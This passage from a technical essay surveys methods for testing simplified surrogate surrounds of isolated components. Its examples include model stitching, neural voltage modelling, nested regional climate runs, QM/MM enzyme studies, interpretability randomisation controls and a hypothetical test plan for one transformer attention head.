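A trained connection can also hide a mismatch between two complete networks. In model stitching, a small trained adapter connects the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. Researchers use this method to measure how interchangeable the two networks' internal representations are. The paper *Model Stitching*, which extends the method to networks of different designs, traces it to work by Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015. The combined network can perform well even if the two networks represent different information at the point where they join.

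Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that networks can be stitched together successfully even when they do not represent similar information. They stitched together networks with very different biases, and networks trained for different tasks on different kinds of data. They even stitched clustered random noise into image classifiers. This could work if, for example, there is one cluster of noise for each type of image. The adapter can then learn to convert each cluster into an activation that the receiving network associates with that type. The network gives the right answers, although the noise contains no information about what any image looks like.

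What the adapter learns depends on its training target. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that adapters trained to improve task performance worked well but failed basic checks, such as identifying the corresponding layers in networks of the same design. It recommends training the adapter to match the receiving network's usual activations at the join.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that direct matching can be too strict, because it penalises differences that later layers ignore, while training on the final output can be too forgiving. It instead trains the adapter so that the later layers, up to the one before the output, behave as they do in the intact receiving network. This would make it harder for the adapter to reach the right answer through unusual activations, while allowing differences that have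 no effect.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights to measure unwanted learning by the adapter. This is a useful control. If the combined network performs almost as well with a random source as with a trained one, most of its performance comes from what the adapter learned rather than from the source's training. Researchers could use a similar control for the linear map that corrects pruned neurons, or for the bridges between sparse and dense models, by training the same connection on a randomised source and comparing the scores.

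## Methods for testing the interface

The image classifiers that researchers stitched to clustered noise gave the right answers, so checking only the final output would have missed the problem. Researchers can test a surrogate surround more thoroughly in six ways. Some need only samples of the signals that cross the boundary, while others need a complete system that researchers can run and alter, such as a transformer or a detailed simulation.

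### Comparing the signals at the boundary

For this test, a researcher collects the signals that enter the component in the real system and the signals that the surrogate surround sends it under the same condition. The comparison has four steps:

1. Compare each signal on its own, including its average, spread and extreme values.
2. Compare the relations between signals, such as the correlation of each pair and the variance of their sum.
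3. Compare the timing, such as how long fluctuations last and how far one signal lags behind another.
4. Train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to tell real samples from surrogate ones. Then test it on samples it has not seen.

A classifier can find differences that nobody thought to look for, especially those that appear only when many signals are combined. In the earlier example of 1,000 cells with a correlation of 0.01, a researcher who looked at one pair would need about 40,000 short windows of activity before the correlation was two standard errors from zero. If the totals are roughly normally distributed, a classifier that saw only the number of active cells in a single window could tell whether the cells were correlated or independent about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

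A result near 50% is convincing only if the classifier could have found a difference. With 1,000 test samples, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 52% is compatible with guessing. As a control, the researcher can damage the real signals, for example by shuffling them between trials, and check that the classifier detects the change.

A classifier may distinguish real signals from surrogate ones by a difference that the component ignores, so high accuracy does not always mean that the surrogate surround is inadequate. To find out whether the difference matters, the researcher has to feed both sets of signals to the component and compare its behaviour.

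This test cannot detect a surround that fails to respond. The classifier would do no better than chance at distinguishing a perfect replay of recorded signals from the real ones, yet replayed feedback can greatly overestimate the effect of an intervention. The test also requires the real signals, so neuroscientists can compare only the inputs they have measured.

### Running the complete system first

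A full-model comparison tests the component's behaviour instead of its input. It helps to begin by feeding the component the unsimplified boundary signals saved from the full run. *A regional implementation of a mixed finite-element, semi-implicit dynamical core* (2025) uses this principle to design a limited-area weather model. If the data at the edges come from a larger run with the same resolution and numerical methods, the limited-area run should give identical results, apart from small numerical differences. Any larger difference at this stage comes from an error in the method or the program, not from simplification. Once the two runs match, the researcher can simplify one thing at a time.

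A network of point neurons cannot produce the slow voltages that electrodes record in the brain, so neuroscientists calculate them with a *hybrid scheme*. They first simulate the spikes in a network, usually of point neurons. They then deliver these spikes to detailed neurons that are not connected to one another and are used only to calculate the voltages. *Estimation of neural network model parameters from local field potentials (LFPs)* applies the scheme to a network with two populations, using one reconstructed cell shape for each. The calculated voltages cannot be checked against correct ones from the original network, because its point neurons do not produce any.

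Testing the scheme requires a network in which the same detailed neurons produce both the spikes and the voltages. In *Multimodal Modeling of Neural Network Activity*, Hagen, Næss and colleagues (2018) presented software that can simulate such networks. In *Brain signal predictions from multi-scale networks using a linearized framework*, Hagen, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) simulated a connected network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons and saved every spike, the position of every synapse and the resulting voltages. They then disconnected the neurons and replayed the saved spikes at the same synapses. The neurons were the component, and the replayed spikes were the surrogate surround. With nothing else changed, the voltages matched the saved ones exactly.

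The researchers then replaced the synapses and ion channels with linear approximations and measured the error in two ways:

R² = (correlation between approximate and true signal)²

r = (standard deviation of approximate signal) / (standard deviation of true signal)

R² and r should both be 1. R² measures whether the signals rise and fall together, and r measures whether they have the same size. An approximation with the right shape but twice the right size would have an R² of 1 and an r of 2, so a researcher who reported only R² would miss the error.

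This error did occur when the approximation ignored the extra leak that open synapses cause. The voltages were about twice too large and a few milliseconds late. When the approximation included the leak, both measures were close to 1 at every depth except the one where the voltage changes sign. Simplifying the ion channels made hardly any difference, so the approximation could omit that detail but not the leak.

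Hagen and colleagues also tested a simpler method that uses only the firing rate of each population:

voltage(t) = Σ (ν_X ∗ H_YX)(t), over all pairs of populations X and Y

Here ν_X is the firing rate of population X. The *kernel* H_YX is the average time course of the voltage that one spike in X causes through its synapses on Y, and ∗ adds up the effects of all recent spikes. Each kernel requires only one simulation of a detailed neuron. The predictions were about as accurate as those of the hybrid scheme for frequencies up to about 300 hertz. They were worse at the upper electrodes when the neurons fired more synchronously, and with a more realistic type of excitatory neuron.

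In all these comparisons, the spikes came from the detailed network. The results therefore support the conversion from spikes to voltages, but they do not show that a simpler network would produce the right spikes. In a final demonstration, Hagen and colleagues used a network of point neurons tuned to imitate the detailed network's average rates and rhythms. The resulting voltages looked plausible, but there were no true voltages for this network to compare them with.

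### The Big-Brother experiment

Climate scientists have a well-established version of the full-model comparison. A regional climate model simulates the weather over a limited area in detail and takes the conditions at its edges from a coarser global model. If its results differ from real weather, the cause could be the regional model, the edges or the observations. Denis, Laprise and Caya (2002), in *Downscaling ability of one-way nested regional climate models*, separated the effect of the edges from the other two as follows:

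1. Run the regional model over a large area. This run is the Big Brother.
2. Remove the small-scale features from its output, to imitate a coarse global model.
3. Use the filtered output to drive the same model over a smaller area inside the first. This run is the Little Brother.
4. Compare the climate of the two runs in the area they share.

Both runs use the same model, so any difference must come from the coarser information and the way the Little Brother uses it. *A Test for Evaluating the Downscaling Ability* (Denis, 2002), the doctoral thesis that contains this work, gives the details. The Big Brother had 196 by 196 grid points, 45 kilometres apart, and the Little Brother had 100 by 100. The Little Brother received information at its edges every three hours, at a resolution six times coarser than the model's own grid. The table gives the correlations between the two runs for averages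 over one February in eastern North America.

| Quantity | Whole pattern | Small-scale features only |
|---|---|---|
| Air pressure at sea level | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Temperature near the surface | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Precipitation | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Rotation of the air, about 5.5 km up | 0.97 | 0.38 |

The whole patterns agree well, but this is a fairly easy test because the Little Brother receives the large-scale features through its edges. The small-scale features are a better test because it has to create them itself. For precipitation, the correlation of these small-scale features was 0.60 over land and 0.40 over the ocean. Denis and colleagues report that the model reproduces small features best where the surface strongly affects the weather. The surface is part of the Little Brother, so it can restore some of the detail that the edges lack. A test of a brain model or a circuit could likewise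 separate what the surrogate surround supplies directly from what the component has to compute.

Denis then degraded the boundary information to find out how coarse and how infrequent it could be. Results were acceptable with information up to 12 times coarser than the grid. The longest acceptable interval between updates was between six and twelve hours. Antic, Laprise and colleagues (2005), in *Testing the downscaling ability of a one-way nested regional climate model*, repeated the experiment in the mountainous west of North America, again varying the resolution and the interval. Researchers who couple brain simulators could look for similar limits by lengthening the averaging window or the time between exchanges.

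The Little Brother cannot affect the conditions at its edges, so this experiment does not test whether the surround responds. If a researcher changed the land surface in the small area, they would have to make the same change in the Big Brother for the two runs to be comparable.

Another limitation is that the reference itself may be wrong. In *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025), a neural network accounted for 87% of the variation in medical insurance costs, and a linear model trained on the same data accounted for 78%. Eshbaugh then trained a second linear model to imitate the network. It reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in the real costs, so it did worse than the linear model trained directly on the cost data. Similarly, a surrogate surround that closely matches a detailed brain simulation could be a poor match for the brain.

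### Moving the boundary outward

If a researcher cannot run the complete system in detail, enlarging the detailed part can reveal whether the boundary is in the wrong place. The researcher chooses a result to measure and a tolerance for changes in it, then moves more of the surround into the detailed part, recalibrates what remains outside and measures the result again. If the result changes by less than the tolerance over several enlargements, it probably no longer depends on the boundary. Without recalibration, the enlarged part may receive some of its input twice, as in the large cortex model.

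Chemists use this test in simulations of enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells. Quantum mechanics describes a reaction accurately but is very slow to compute, so chemists use it only for atoms near the reaction and typically represent the rest as simple particles with fixed charges. Kulik, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *How Large Should the QM Region Be in QM/MM Calculations?*, varied the quantum region in one enzyme from 64 atoms, which covered only the reacting molecules, to 940, almost a third of the protein. When they added parts of the protein in order of distance from the reacting molecules, the energy barrier of the reaction approached its final value only at about 500 to 600 atoms. So many were needed because charge moved between the protein and the reacting molecules, which fixed charges cannot reproduce. When they instead chose the parts whose charge shifted most,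 200 to 300 atoms were enough.

Jindal and Warshel (2016) studied the same enzyme in *Exploring the Dependence of QM/MM Calculations of Enzyme Catalysis on the Size of the QM Region* and found that enlarging the region beyond the reaction's immediate surroundings changed the barrier little. Their simulations sampled many arrangements of the atoms. The reaction's overall energy change was somewhat more sensitive to the region's size. The necessary size thus seems to depend on the method and the quantity of interest, so a researcher cannot simply adopt a size from another study.

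The width of the interface can matter as well as its position. *YingLong-weather* (2024) describes an AI weather model for a limited area that takes outside information from a strip around that area. A strip that is too narrow leaves out information the forecast needs, and errors were smallest with a strip 207 kilometres wide.

A result can also stop changing before the model includes everything that affects it. For example, small enlargements within one column of the whisker area would not have added the long horizontal connections from outside the column that layer 5 neurons need. Adding the parts with the strongest influence first, rather than the nearest, reduces this risk. In a transformer, researchers can eliminate the risk by continuing until the whole network runs normally.

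### Applying the same intervention to both systems

To test whether a surrogate surround responds correctly, a researcher makes the same change in the complete system and in the isolated one. The changes should be of a size that occurs naturally, and the researcher should choose them before seeing any results. If a change alters the output by d in the complete system and by e in the isolated one, the researcher can fit

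e = b · d

across many interventions. The slope b should be close to 1, and the points should lie close to the line. Correlation alone is not enough. Cutting the loop in the minimal model of feedback, with a strength of 4, leaves d and e perfectly correlated but makes b equal to 5. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar problem in replacement models, whose errors over many layers were worst in the size of an effect.

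Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, apply the same interventions to different language models. They ask whether an open model, whose internal activations anyone can read, can help explain a closed model that people can use only through a company's servers. This work tests whole models as stand-ins for other whole models, not one part inside a simplified surround. Its three levels of agreement are still useful for testing an interface:

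- *Outputs*: do the two models favour the same answer, and by how much?
- *Attributions*: when a researcher removes a sentence from the prompt, do the answers of both models change in the same way?
- *Internal mechanisms*: do the activations inside the two models respond to the removal in the same way?

The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each paired with a passage of text, and eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Chlenski and colleagues measured the output as the logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's. A sentence's attribution is the change in this number when the sentence is removed. The method therefore requires access to some of a closed model's probabilities, which ruled out the Claude and GPT-5 families.

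| Level | Measurement | Models compared | Median r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Preference between the two answers | All | 0.72 |
| Attributions | Change when one sentence is missing | All | 0.45 |
| Internal mechanisms | Average attention to each part of the prompt | Open only | 0.90 |
| Internal mechanisms | Size of the change in the final activations | Open only | 0.84 |
| Internal mechanisms | Direction of this change relative to the answer | Open only | 0.20 |

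The median r² was 0.45, well above the 0.175 from shuffled attributions and well below the 0.913 or more from repeating the same measurement. The models' answers therefore depend partly, but not entirely, on the same sentences. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, the median fell to 0.17.

The lower rows of the table help explain this partial agreement. Let Δz be the change in a model's final activation vector when a sentence is missing, and let v be the direction that separates the two answers. The attribution is

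Δℓ = |Δz| · |v| · cos(angle between Δz and v)

The length of Δz was largely consistent across models, but its angle was not, and the angle determines whether the change affects the answer. Similar attention patterns were also poor evidence of similar reasons, since the attention in one model accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions.

Part of the gap between the first two rows arises because most models answer correctly. For questions whose correct answer was "yes", the medians were 0.50 for outputs and 0.43 for attributions. For "no" questions, they were 0.41 and 0.43. When both models answered correctly, the attributions agreed more than the outputs did, although Chlenski and colleagues point out that this comparison selects prompts by their results. The study therefore doesn't show that models usually reach the same answer for different reasons. It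 does establish that agreement at one level cannot replace a measurement at another.

Like any correlation, these scores don't detect differences in scale, so r² stays the same if one model's effects are all five times larger. Chlenski and colleagues accept this limitation because different models may use different scales. A surrogate surround should reproduce the original scale, so a test of an interface should report the slope as well as r².

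An intervention test covers only the interventions the researcher tries. In a living brain, it also requires an experiment, such as the muscimol injections used to test predictions about layer 6.

### Exchanging one surrogate surround for another

This test, which needs no access to the complete system, is to study the component with several surrogate surrounds and keep the conclusions that hold with all of them. The surrounds should have different weaknesses. For example, independent random spikes have the right rates but no correlations, a replayed recording has the correlations but cannot respond to the component, and a simple closed-loop model can respond but may get the details wrong. A conclusion that holds with all three is unlikely to result from one of these flaws.

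*AI-Based Regional Emulation for Kilometer-Scale Dynamical Downscaling* (2026) plans tests that change the boundary data given to an AI model of regional weather. The model learned from boundary data at three-hour intervals. The experiments first change the interval to six hours, then switch to a coarser and less accurate source. This order lets the researchers tell which of the two changes causes a loss of accuracy. Later runs use boundary data from simulations of the climates of 1980–2010 and 2070–2100.

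Chlenski and colleagues checked one of their findings by exchanging one stand-in model for another. With Qwen 2.5-14B as the stand-in for GPT-4o, they tested whether both models relied most on the same sentence of the passage. When one sentence strongly supported the answer, the two models agreed in 82% of cases, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for a simple method based on shared words. For the other prompts, they agreed in 47%. Across six target models, agreement with Qwen was 76–86% when one sentence strongly supported the answer and 43–53% otherwise. With Llama 3.1-8B as the stand-in, the ranges were 70–84% and 42–48%. The percentages depend on the stand-in, but the results with both support the conclusion that explanations transfer better when one sentence provides most of the evidence.

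Swapping one surround for another can also overturn a conclusion. Under a harder ablation, for example, the refusal circuit pushed the model towards compliance. But swapping cannot reveal an error that all the surrounds share, such as the misplaced thalamic synapses in the earlier whisker models.

### Repeating the procedure on a randomised network

Some methods find an explanation whether or not there is anything to explain. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers have a similar problem, because many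 of their methods give plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

They recommend repeating the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network. A copy keeps the original architecture, but random numbers replace its trained weights. If B copies produce scores T₁ to T_B and the real network produces T, the probability of such a high score under random computation is approximately

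p = (1 + number of copies with a score of at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so stronger evidence requires more copies. The repetition has to include every search, calibration and adapter in the original procedure, since any of them could produce a good score by itself.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on *probes*, small classifiers that predict a property of the text from a network's activations. They compared probes on BERT, a language model from Google, with probes on 20 randomised copies of it. Probes for whether a film review is positive did much better than guessing in every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies in any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, remained significant only in the middle layers.

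The result depends on what the researcher randomises. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues tested whether a model represents where places are. They kept the trained vectors that represent each token and randomised only the later computation. These vectors already contain some geographical information, so a fully random network would have been too weak a baseline. The last layers of the trained model still did better than the random copies, which suggests that the later computation adds information about location.

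A high score on random copies would mean that the surrogate surround, or the way the researcher fitted it, can produce the score without a trained component. Méloux and colleagues call this test a very low bar. A procedure that passes may still find only one of several explanations that fit equally well, as happened with the XOR circuits.

### An illustrative test plan for one attention head

The following plan is hypothetical. Suppose a researcher believes that one attention head in a twelve-layer transformer copies a person's name to the end of a sentence, and that removing the head makes the model less likely to predict that name. The component under study is this head. In the surrogate surround, the MLPs and a few earlier heads run normally, while every other head is fixed at its average output over sentences of the same type.

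Before starting, the researcher sets aside 1,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 for the final test. The main score is the R², across prompts, between the head's output in the isolated run and its output in the full model. A head reads the residual stream through three smaller vectors (queries, keys and values), so the researcher compares boundary signals using these vectors rather than the whole stream.

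| Step | Test | Pass criterion | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replace the averages with the activations recorded on the same prompt | Output matches the full model except for rounding | Correct the program |
| 2 | Let five more earlier heads run normally at a time, on tuning prompts | Head's output changes by less than 5% twice in a row | Continue until all earlier heads run |
| 3 | Repeat the whole procedure on 99 randomised copies, on tuning prompts | At most four copies reach the real score (p ≤ 0.05) | Choose a more demanding score |
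| 4 | Train a classifier on the head's queries, keys and values, on tuning prompts | Accuracy of 60% or less on prompts left out of its training | Use activations from other prompts instead of averages, and return to step 1 |
| 5 | Compare the isolated run with the full model, on final prompts | R² of at least 0.9, and a ratio of standard deviations between 0.9 and 1.1 | Make no claim about the head from the isolated run |
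| 6a | Swap names in the prompt in both systems, on final prompts | Slope between 0.8 and 1.25 for changes in the head's output, with a correlation of at least 0.9 | Make no claim about how the head responds to names |
| 6b | Remove the head in both systems, on final prompts | Same criterion, for changes in the lead of the right name | Drop the claim about the head's effect on the answer |
| 7 | Exchange the averages for activations from other prompts, on final prompts | Steps 5, 6a and 6b give the same verdicts | Keep only the claims that pass with both surrounds |

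Step 6b could easily fail even if the earlier steps succeed, because later heads held at their averages cannot compensate for the missing head. If it does, the researcher could still claim that the head copies the name, but would have to measure its importance in the full model.

The thresholds are examples, and a real study would need to justify them, for instance by measuring how much the scores vary between random halves of the tuning prompts. Steps 1 to 4 don't use the final prompts, so the researcher can repeat them as often as necessary. Anyone who changes the surrogate surround after step 5 needs a new set of final prompts, because the results on the old ones may have influenced the change.
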